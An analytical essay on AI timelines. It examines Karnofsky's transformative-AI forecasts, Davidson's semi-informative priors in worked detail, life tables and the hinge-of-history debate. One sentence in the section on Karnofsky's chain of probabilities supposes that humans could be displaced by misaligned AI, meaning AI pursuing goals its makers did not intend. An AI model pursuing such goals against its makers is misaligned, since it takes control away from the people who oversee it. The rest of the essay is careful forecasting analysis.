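# Will transformative AI arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today? The evidence for and against

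## The claim, its terms and Karnofsky's 2021 summary

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give them as probabilities by date, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. The most debated timelines are for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters think it will probably arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today.

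The best-known statement of the case is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021), which summarizes a set of technical reports that approached the question in different ways. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of those reports to guide its grant-making. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

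The claim is false if everyone alive today dies before transformative AI arrives. "Probably" means a chance above 50%. The forecasts are for when the technology is developed, so the claim could come true some years before economic statistics show it. People can still disagree about what counts as transformative and how long a lifetime is.

### Transformative AI, PASTA and AGI

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to usher in a "new, qualitatively different future." He counts the emergence of humans, the agricultural revolution and the industrial revolution as earlier changes on that scale. The definition conveys the size of the change but includes no measurable criterion for judging whether it has happened.

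Comparing AI with the industrial revolution does not settle much either. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840. It grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and software contributed to much of that growth, so one could argue that ordinary computing already meets the definition. A stricter version requires software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, which means very roughly 30% a year, since it now grows by a few percent. Economists could check this version, but it excludes slow transformations, such as one in which machines could end up controlling an economy that had grown at 1% a year for 150 years.

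Partly to avoid such trouble, Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, concentrated on a narrower target he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or many working together. He singled out research because automating it could create a feedback loop. New ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. The computers of 2021 helped with innovation, but people remained the bottleneck. AI that could do the research could also be copied, and the copies could look for cheaper ways to make more copies.

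The definition of PASTA is also imprecise, because it does not state how large the speed-up must be. A scientist from 1900 might think that computers had already automated most of science, given how much calculation and drawing they now do. Going from 90% to 99% automation could take years and happen without any jump in growth. Karnofsky predicts a dramatic acceleration once humans are no longer the bottleneck, but this does not follow from the definition.

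Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broader and more familiar term, means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. AGI would include PASTA, since research consists of cognitive tasks, but PASTA would not require AGI. A system might run a laboratory's research program well but handle divorce cases poorly. So the chance of PASTA by a given date should be at least as high as the forecast chance of AGI by that date.

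Discussions of timelines often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that AI will match humans at cognitive work. The second is that such AI will transform the economy, which also depends on what firms and governments do with it and on how much of production is physical. The third, and most ambitious, is that this is the most important century in human history.

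Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, connects these with a chain of conditional probabilities. If transformative AI arrives this century, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon afterward stop being the main force in world events. They might be replaced by "digital people" (minds running on computers) or by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever is then in charge will be able to build a stable, galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years. Multiplying two thirds by a half twice gives one sixth, or about 17%, which is near the bottom of the 15–30% chance he gives to this being the most important century "in one sense or another." The two-thirds estimate covers only the arrival of transformative AI, so doubts about a galaxy-wide civilization don't count against it.

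### Probabilities, medians and priors

A timeline in this sense is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster spreads 100 percentage points across the years in which the event might happen, and may assign some to "never."

Suppose a city starts digging a rail tunnel in 2026, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance that it opens by 2030, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2040, which leaves 20% for later or never. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, here 2034. It is not a deadline, because the forecaster thinks the tunnel is just as likely to open later or never. It also need not be the most likely single year.

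The prior is the probability that the forecaster held before considering the specific evidence. In the tunnel's case, the forecaster might have started from 30% for 2034 because three of ten comparable tunnels opened within eight years, then raised the figure to 50% on news that the digging was ahead of schedule. Choosing a prior is harder for transformative AI because nobody agrees on the comparable cases, and a good part of the dispute about timelines is about which prior to start from.

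### How long people now alive will live

Official life tables turn "within the lifetimes of people alive today" into years. In the United States, Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, put life expectancy at birth at 79.0 years and the remaining life expectancy of a 30-year-old at 50.3 years. The world averages are lower. GeoRank, a statistics site that works from the United Nations' life tables, gives 73.8 years for a child born in 2026 and 48.0 more years for a 30-year-old. Thirty is a useful age to look at because it is roughly the median for the world's population, according to Our World in Data's *How old are you compared to the rest of the world?*

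The same tables give the odds of living to a particular year. The figures below start from 2026 and interpolate between the published ages.

| Person in 2026 | Average year of death | Chance of being alive in 2060 | Chance of being alive in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, world | 2100 | about 93% | about 63% |
| Newborn, United States | 2105 | about 97% | about 72% |
| 30-year-old, world | 2074 | about 84% | under 2% |
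| 30-year-old, United States | 2076 | about 87% | under 3% |

These figures are probably too low. They come from period life tables, which apply a single year's death rates to a whole life, as though medicine and living conditions stopped improving. Cohort life tables include expected improvements. The Office for National Statistics, the United Kingdom's statistics agency, publishes both kinds. Its period tables give a British girl born in 2024 a life expectancy of 83.3 years and a boy 79.4. Its cohort tables give 90.2 and 86.9, which takes the average girl to 2114 and the average boy to 2111. The difference is smaller for adults but is still nearly five years at age 26. Even in the agency's pessimistic variant, where death rates improve more slowly, newborn girls average 87.1 years and boys 83.5. The United Nations expects global life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to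 about 77.4 in 2054.

The years 2060 and 2100 are useful for comparing estimates, and Karnofsky and many other forecasters have given probabilities for both. Most people who are now 30 or younger, about half of humanity, should live to see 2060. An average newborn should live until about 2100 on the world tables, and somewhat longer in richer countries. The "lifetimes of people alive today" could even extend to 2124, since the British agency expects 19.1% of girls and 12.0% of boys born in 2024 to reach 100. But a claim that requires only a few surviving centenarians is weaker than what most people have in mind.

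### Karnofsky's table

Karnofsky's 2021 figures imply a chance of somewhat over 10% that transformative AI arrives before 2036, just under 40% between 2036 and 2060, and about 17% between 2060 and 2100. The remaining third covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. His median date is 2060. A straight line between his figures for 2060 and 2100 gives about 56% by 2074, when the average 30-year-old of today dies. On his figures, "probably within your lifetime" holds narrowly for a person of median age and by a wider margin for a newborn.

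He supported these figures with a table of six rows in two groups. The first group, headed "Probability estimates," has two rows, and these are the only ones he treats as forecasts of when transformative AI will come. The other four come under "Angles on the burden of proof." They bear on how strong the specific evidence has to be before anyone should believe a forecast this startling. Only three of the six rows contain probabilities by date:

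| Row | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Karnofsky's use of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% | Estimate |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% | Estimate |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% | Burden of proof |
| *Karnofsky's conclusion* | *over 10%* | *about 50%* | *about two thirds* | |

The survey figures come from a 2017 questionnaire that 352 AI researchers answered. It asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Karnofsky noted that a minority of respondents got slightly different wording and gave much later dates, which suggested to him that the researchers had not thought very hard about the matter.

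Ajeya Cotra developed the biological anchors method at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that humans do, and when that would become cheap enough for somebody to try. Karnofsky found this the most informative of the methods, and his own probabilities for 2036 and 2060 are close to those it gives.

The first argument in the burden-of-proof group is that history contains many centuries, so the chance that any given one is the most important must be small. Karnofsky replied that this century looks unusual even without considering AI. The world economy, for instance, has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history.

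Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used "semi-informative priors" to try to forecast AGI from almost no information about AI itself. He considered only how long people had been trying to build it, how much labor and computing power they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. His best guesses carry wide ranges of 1–18% by 2036, 3–25% by 2060 and 5–35% by 2100. Karnofsky called these figures lower than his own but "not much lower," and concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous. That conclusion is fair for 2036. But Karnofsky's figure is nearly four times Davidson's best guess for 2060 and more than three times his best guess for 2100, so Karnofsky's forecasts for those dates depend heavily on evidence specific to AI.

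The row on economic growth rests on two reports. Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* fitted a curve to the long history of the world economy, in which growth has mostly accelerated, and extended it forward. The curve reaches explosive growth, meaning the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. The other report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, weighed this long-run acceleration against the steady growth of the past 200 years and judged both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. The curve's dates happen to be close to Karnofsky's median, but he warned against relying heavily on them as a projection. He used the row to answer people who say the world does not change that fast.

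The last row concerns a different complaint, that enthusiasts have always said AI was imminent. An Open Philanthropy review of old forecasts found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers commonly exaggerate even that episode. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. A second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was more about commercial software for narrow purposes. Karnofsky concluded that one period of excessive optimism is little reason to dismiss careful estimates made decades later.

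The rows do not all forecast the same thing. Karnofsky acknowledged that presenting a single set of probabilities was a simplification, but argued that every target in the table is at least as demanding as PASTA, so the figures should if anything be too low for PASTA. A more serious worry is that the rows are not independent. Open Philanthropy produced the reports behind four of the six, and Karnofsky, who helped to run it, disclosed this beside the table. Outside specialists reviewed much of the work, with machine learning researchers reading the biological anchors report, economists the one on explosive growth, and academics who study probability the one on priors. Some of them disagreed on significant points. The fitted growth curve and the review of past forecasts had no outside review of their own.

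Karnofsky said there was no expert consensus for or against his probabilities, because no academic field studied the question. The reports drew on neuroscience, growth economics, history and the philosophy of probability as well as on AI, and no ordinary career covers all of these. He also acknowledged that the people discussing the subject were a small, insular group of similar people.

The table reflects the state of AI in 2021, when Karnofsky cited speech recognition and image classification as tasks on which AI competed with humans. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It also does a growing share of those companies' research, but it does not yet do essentially all of it, which PASTA would require.

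## Estimates from the length and scale of past effort

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what chance of AGI by later dates a person could reasonably give if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field at the Dartmouth conference. Each year, this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether they have built AGI yet. Karnofsky's table lists Davidson's estimates as 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

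He uses the usual definition of AGI but also requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work. The isolated forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do, so people who know more should adjust the resulting prior.

### Laplace's rule and the sunrise problem

The method grew out of a puzzle posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? The sun has risen on 100% of those days, but three sunrises in a row would hardly justify certainty about a fourth.

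Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of a sunrise. He started by assuming that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises in N days, the probability of a sunrise the next day is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises. This equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

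By the end of 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

The same rule gives implausibly high probabilities for 1956. It assigns a 50% chance of success to the first trial, so by this rule the scientists at Dartmouth should have seen a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. It rises to 99% if a trial is a month and falls to 83% if a trial is two years. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule implies that it will stand for about one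 more month, because the rule leaves out everything else we know about buildings.

### The four inputs and the formula

Davidson kept Laplace's approach but turned its built-in assumptions into four inputs that a forecaster can choose:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success given to the first unit of effort, before anyone has observed a failure. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
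- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast the estimate falls as failures come in. A higher number means a more stubborn opinion. Laplace's rule sets it at 1.
- The start date determines which failures count. The usual choice is 1956.
- The definition of a trial determines what one attempt is. In the simplest version it is a calendar year.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n/v). With one virtual success this is 1/(1/f + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials produces the same cancellation as before, so the chance of at least one success is:

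m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central choice for calendar years is f = 1/300. From the end of 2020, after 64 failures, the formula gives a chance of 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or about 4%, that AGI is built in the 16 years to the end of 2036. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the number of failures will be 70. The formula then gives a chance of 50/(300 + 70 + 49), or about 12%, over the next 50 years, and 74/(300 + 70 + 73), or about 17%, by the end of 2100.

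The answer depends heavily on f:

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | Next 50 years, from the end of 2026 | By 2100, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 41% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 30% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 23% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 12% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 4% | 6% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |

Counting calendar years makes AGI probable within an average newborn's lifetime, to about 2100, only on Laplace's own assumption, and then only just.

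With one virtual success, if f is 1/N, there is a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. A forecaster who picks 1/300 therefore gives AGI, as of 1956, a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years and a 25% chance of arriving within the first 100.

This weakens a common argument for skepticism, that AGI must be far off because people have tried for decades and failed. When f is 1/300, 64 failures lower the annual chance only to 1/364, and when f is 1/1000, only to 1/1064. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 can't justify that estimate by the record of failure alone, and must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failures do greatly lower the estimate of anyone who started out very optimistic. Under Laplace's rule, the annual chance falls from 1/2 to 1/66.

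The number of virtual successes, v, and the start date matter much less. To choose v, Davidson asked how far 50 failures should lower an estimated annual chance of 1/100. With v at 0.1, the estimate drops to 1/600, which he thought was an overreaction. With v at 10, even 100 failures lower it only to 1/110. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With f at 1/300, reducing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%.

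A start date of 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have, raises the figure to 4.8%. A start date of 5000 BC, since when people have arguably been trying to automate their work, cuts it to 0.2% if every ancient year counts as much as a modern one. Because technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, Davidson also weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The whole period before 1956 then came to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

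### Reference classes for ambitious technologies

Davidson set f by analogy. He took four reference classes, worked out what f each one suggested, and combined them by judgment.

He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes from areas such as physics, medicine and transportation, with a median completion time of 75 years. An optimistic reading gives AGI a 50% chance within 50 years of effort, or an f of 1/50. Because the list leaves out failures, he also made a conservative estimate of 25% within 100 years, or an f of 1/300. He thought anything below 1/3000 was hard to defend, since it would mean a chance of only about 3% after a century of work. In a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, he favored at least a 5% chance within the first 50 years, which implies at least 1% by 2036 and 7% by 2100.

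Two other classes set upper limits on f. The first is the set of technologies that scientists in 2020 were trying to build and that could transform society. A method that gives AGI a high probability should not imply that several of the others will also arrive soon. If there were ten such projects and we should expect fewer than half of one to succeed per decade, f should be below 1/100. The second class is historical. Davidson assumed that two developments so far have transformed work and society as AGI might, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one development that could count as the next, so it can't be more likely than the whole group, and f should be below 1/130.

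The last class is famous mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that mathematicians had about a 1/170 chance of settling a particular open conjecture each year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considered it the least informative because proving a theorem is so unlike building AGI.

Davidson settled on a range for f of 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all the arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Davidson did not work out what f these would give, though they would presumably lower it.

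The method can give alchemy lower odds than AGI, because people have tried to make gold for far longer, few researchers work on it now, and there is more reason to think it impossible. Still, the choice of f is largely a guess about failed projects that nobody has counted. The successes on his list took a median of 75 years, whereas an f of 1/300 implies a median of 299, and most of that gap is an allowance for those uncounted projects. A forecaster choosing f in 2021 also knew that 64 years had passed without AGI and may have chosen a lower f as a result, which would count those years twice because the formula already adjusts for them.

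### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because many more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because research usually has diminishing returns. In a standard economic model of innovation, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, whether the field is small or large. Percentages also make sense if we don't know whether AGI needs ten times the past effort or a million times.

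A field that grows at a steady rate completes the same number of these trials every year, and a faster-growing field completes more. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson took as the normal rate. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before his report. At that rate, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of research in a field growing at the normal rate.

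The same formula then applies, in ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With f still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. The number of years to 2036 rises by a factor of two and a half, but the chance rises by less because the faster growth also adds to the past failures.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to train an AI system. To convert between research and computing power, Davidson used an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years. Cumulative research had roughly doubled in that time, and a 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings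 of computing power. On these assumptions, each tenfold increase in computing power counts for about 11 ordinary years.

His figures imply nearly 18 such tenfold increases between 1956 and the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in 2020, mostly from falling prices and the rest from higher spending. His estimate for 2036 was about 7% if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and about 12% if it cost $100 billion. He also tried setting f from more speculative estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, which gave higher answers. Averaging the approaches brought the computing-power estimate for 2036 to about 15%.

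### The weighted mixture

Davidson could not say which definition of a trial was right, so he gave each some weight as of 1956, along with some weight on AGI being impossible. To account for the absence of AGI by 2020, he then multiplied each weight by the probability of that outcome under the corresponding version. If two versions start with equal weight, and the probability of no AGI by 2020 is 50% under one and 25% under the other, their weights become two thirds and one third.

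Every failure to build AGI makes it more likely that AGI is impossible. Suppose that possibility starts with a weight of 20%, and a calendar-year version with f at 1/300 has the other 80%. Past failures then raise the 20% to 23%. With f at 1/10 they would raise it to 67%, which Davidson thought far too large a jump. He took this as a further reason to keep f low.

The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with others that force readers to dig for them. These are the main assumptions and results in the published report:

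| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly 2000 or similar |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| *AGI by 2036* | *1%* | *8%* | *18%* |
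| *AGI by 2100* | *5%* | *20%* | *35%* |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition. The low and high columns are fairly extreme, since each combines several choices that shift the estimate in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives intermediate central-case probabilities of about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. The median date falls after 2100 in all three columns. On this evidence alone, AGI will probably not arrive within the lifetimes of most people alive today, although a one-in-five chance is far from negligible.

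### Objections to the method

One academic reviewer of the report objected to expressing this kind of ignorance as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50% for heads, but we have much better grounds for the first figure. The reviewer wanted a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and a decision rule that accounts for the lack of confidence.

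The difference can change what people should do. Suppose four of five equally weighted forecasts say AGI is far off and one says it is near. Preparing is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Averaging the forecasts gives preparing an expected value of 0.6, which is less than the 1 from not preparing. A cautious planner who wants to limit the worst regret would prepare anyway, because preparing can turn out at most 1 worse than not preparing, while not preparing can turn out 2 worse than preparing. This objection concerns how to use the estimate, and the reviewer thought the central figure about as reasonable as any other single number. But the objection does mean that the range from 5% to 35% by 2100 is more informative than the 20% in the middle.

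A commenter on the online forum LessWrong made a harsher criticism in response to a copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*. The commenter argued that a "first trial" at building AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, let alone one that bears on every later trial. In the commenter's view, hindsight shows that attempts at any particular invention had essentially no chance until the prerequisites were in place, after which success became almost inevitable.

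Another commenter offered Thomas Edison's light bulb as a counterexample. Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, each with about the same small chance of working, and could have succeeded early if he had started with carbonized cotton thread. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer effort. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without making an electric bulb. By Edison's time, dozens of designs already existed, and the first patent was about 40 years old.

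The critic has the better account of how inventions happen, but a forecaster who knows only that nobody has succeeded yet can't tell whether AI is at the stage of the Greeks or of Edison. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the chance of success starts near zero and rises later. He held the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed, which moved probability from the early years to later ones. With f at 1/300, this shift raised the 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 5.4% for two required achievements and to 6.9% for a hundred.

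That result holds only while the forecaster has no idea how many steps are left. With Laplace's generous f of 1/2, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one step is left, 4% if two independent steps are left and 0.8% if three are. Reliable knowledge of the remaining steps would therefore affect the forecast much more than the length of past effort does.

Davidson's more general reply is that the method doesn't need the idea of trials. It can be treated as a probability curve for the total effort AGI might take, and one can then ask whether a different curve would change the result. With f at 1/300, a forecaster who never learned from failure would give 5.2% by 2036 instead of 4.2%. With f at 1/100, the figures are 15% and 8.9%. Davidson expected other reasonable curves to change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that his argument for this was not conclusive. By comparison,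 moving f from 1/1000 to 1/100 changes the result by a factor of six.

So the choice of inputs does drive the result, as he says. This answers the complaint about trials, but the estimate still depends on the reference classes, which he considers weak. The method also can't represent confidence that AGI will arrive by some end point, because its curves always have long tails lasting centuries. A forecaster with good reason to expect AGI between 2050 and 2070 would need a different model.

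### Growth in the inputs since 2021

Several more years have passed without AGI, which lowers the estimate. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI through 2025 would reduce his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6% if inputs grew as he originally forecast. But AI companies have greatly expanded their staffs and training runs, and this faster growth in inputs raises the estimate by fitting more trials into the remaining years.

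If the largest training run at the end of 2026 used a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3, six calendar years would count as about 33 ordinary years of failure. With f at 1/300, the chance that the next thousandfold increase produces AGI would be about 6%, almost the same as for the last one. If the next increase takes six years instead of twelve, that 6% chance is reached in half the time. Rapid growth therefore raises the probability of AGI by any fixed date, and past growth that did not produce AGI offsets only a little of that increase.

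But rapid growth can't make AGI probable this century if f is that low. The formula gives a probability above 50% only when the number of future trials exceeds 1/f + n − 1. In this example, that means about 525 ordinary years, or 48 more tenfold increases in computing power, which is unrealistic. The number of researchers can't grow quickly for long either. Davidson noted that growth of 12.9% a year until 2100 would produce about 360 million AI researchers, roughly 5% of today's world population. In his central forecast, growth slows to about 4% after 2036.

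He did mention that AI systems might get around this limit by adding to the effective number of researchers. If we count the research that AI now does at the leading AI companies, researcher-years could grow much faster than they do through hiring. But that requires judging how many human researchers an AI system equals, and the forecaster who has been in isolation since 1956 has no basis for doing so.

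### If AGI may already exist

All these calculations assume that nobody has built AGI yet. This was easy to accept in 2021, when Davidson listed running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research as things AI was not close to doing as well as people. The assumption is now open to dispute, and much of the dispute is about definitions. One of the LessWrong commenters remarked that a system might be AGI only to some degree, while the method treats AGI as either built or not.

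Davidson's definition requires AI to match any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost. A system that did most office work as well as a typical employee would not meet it, though it would meet some looser definitions. He conceded that the judgments behind f were too rough to reflect small changes in the definition. The method could therefore give nearly the same probability for a milestone AI has just reached and for one decades away.

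A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that existing systems already qualify as AGI, and who otherwise accepts an f of 1/300, should put the chance of AGI by the end of 2076 at about 21% instead of 12%. The count of failures is more reliable for PASTA, which AI has not yet reached. But PASTA is easier to achieve than AGI, so it would justify a higher f than Davidson chose.

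## Whether the claim needs extraordinary evidence

Davidson's starting probabilities come from the short history of AI research. Many people who hear Karnofsky's forecast start from a far lower figure, because they distrust any suggestion that they live at a turning point in history. Karnofsky calls this the "That's too wild" reaction and says he shared it for years. As an argument, it has four steps:

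1. History contains a very large number of centuries, most of them probably still to come.
2. Only one or a few can be pivotal, meaning that events in them settle how the rest of history goes.
3. Before looking at specific evidence, we have no reason to think ours is one of them, so the chance is tiny.
4. Only very strong evidence could overcome so small a chance, and the arguments about AI are not that strong.

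### The hinge of history

*Are we living at the hinge of history?*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2020), gives the fullest version of the argument. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, who applied it to the next few centuries. MacAskill tested a narrower claim, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He wanted to know whether philanthropists should spend now or invest for later, so he measured influence by how much good a donor could expect to do with a given sum.

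For his prior he used the self-sampling assumption, which tells you to treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. By this rule, your chance of being among the million most influential people is a million divided by the total. Karnofsky put the same objection in terms of centuries. The answer depends enormously on what one counts:

| Count | Total | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
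| Centuries in the next 1,000 years | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Centuries, if humans are 50,000 years old and halfway through their history | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Centuries, if humans are 5 million years old and halfway through | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Centuries, if civilization lasts billions of years | over 10 million | under 1 in 10 million |
| People still to come, if humanity has a fairly modest future | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
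| People still to come, if humanity settles 0.1% of the galaxy's stars | a trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion |

MacAskill then asked how strong the evidence would have to be. Statisticians measure this with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this factor gives the new odds. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a factor of about 3, and by one convention a factor of 100 is "decisive." Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million.

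MacAskill acknowledged that improbable things happen. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet we don't doubt the order we see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. He thought that finding oneself at the hinge of history was suspicious in the same way, and that faulty reasoning was a more likely explanation. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. For example, the Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages."

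In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) objected that MacAskill had replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive to fill the galaxy, whereas Parfit called our time a hinge partly because we might not survive it. If the size of the future is uncertain, we should average the probabilities that each possible size implies, not the sizes themselves. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of lasting 10 more centuries and a 90% chance of lasting 10 million. The average future is about 9 million centuries long, which suggests a 1 in 9 million chance that our century is the hinge. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 10% of 1 in 10 plus 90% of 1 in 10 million, or about 1%.

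In Mogensen's example, a 10% chance that the present generation is the last raises MacAskill's lowest figure by at least thirteen orders of magnitude. The correction is sound, but nearly all the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, so it does little to support Karnofsky's picture of a civilization lasting billions of years.

MacAskill's second argument was that influence grows with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and would have done more good by leaving money to us, and we should expect our descendants to know more than we do. Mogensen replied that this argument requires us to be the most influential people so far, which the self-sampling assumption also makes unlikely. MacAskill's argument is about when to give money away and has no bearing on when AI will arrive.

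### Facts that make this century unusual

Karnofsky replied to the argument from the number of centuries by saying that ours is not a random draw. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among its earliest members. Civilization took only about 10,000 years to reach computers and space probes, so he thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that we launch a galaxy-wide civilization in the next 10,000. That is about 1 in 1,000 per century. He said this was roughly 100 times too low to match his own estimate of the chance that this is the most important century, but that estimate is 15–30%, so the gap is 150 to 300 times.

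MacAskill's concessions lead to the same figure. He thought rapid economic growth was the best argument against his own position, because it has to be a brief phase. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. So anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling in the 10,000-year period we live in. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 for each century. MacAskill denied that growth makes this century more likely to be the most influential than the ones soon to follow.

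The same facts are even weaker evidence about when AI will arrive. A fact is evidence that AI will come soon only if we would be less likely to observe it in a world where AI comes late. Our early place in history doesn't meet this condition, as an example in Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* inadvertently shows. He imagines someone who thinks expansion through the galaxy will take another 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, that person's forecast and Karnofsky's are less than a pixel apart, so both imply that we live at an extraordinary time. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects his forecast merely because it makes our era special. But it also means that our early place in history is not evidence for AI arriving in 2060 rather than in tens of thousands of years.

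*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that Karnofsky never argues that a fast-growing century is more likely to produce transformative AI. MacAskill does argue this, on the grounds that when technology advances quickly, we work through the possible inventions faster and are more likely to reach any particular one. But Karnofsky thinks current growth could last up to about 80 more centuries. A forecaster who knew only that transformative AI would arrive during that period would give each century a chance of about 1%.

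The essay also criticizes his advice to be open to wild changes over several decades. General uncertainty means AI could arrive later as well as sooner, so it isn't a reason to think AI will arrive by a particular date.

That argument has to rest on facts about AI, such as how recently people began trying to build it. Facts like these changed MacAskill's mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. One reason was that investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. That rise gives a reason to single out a particular decade, which economic growth in general does not.

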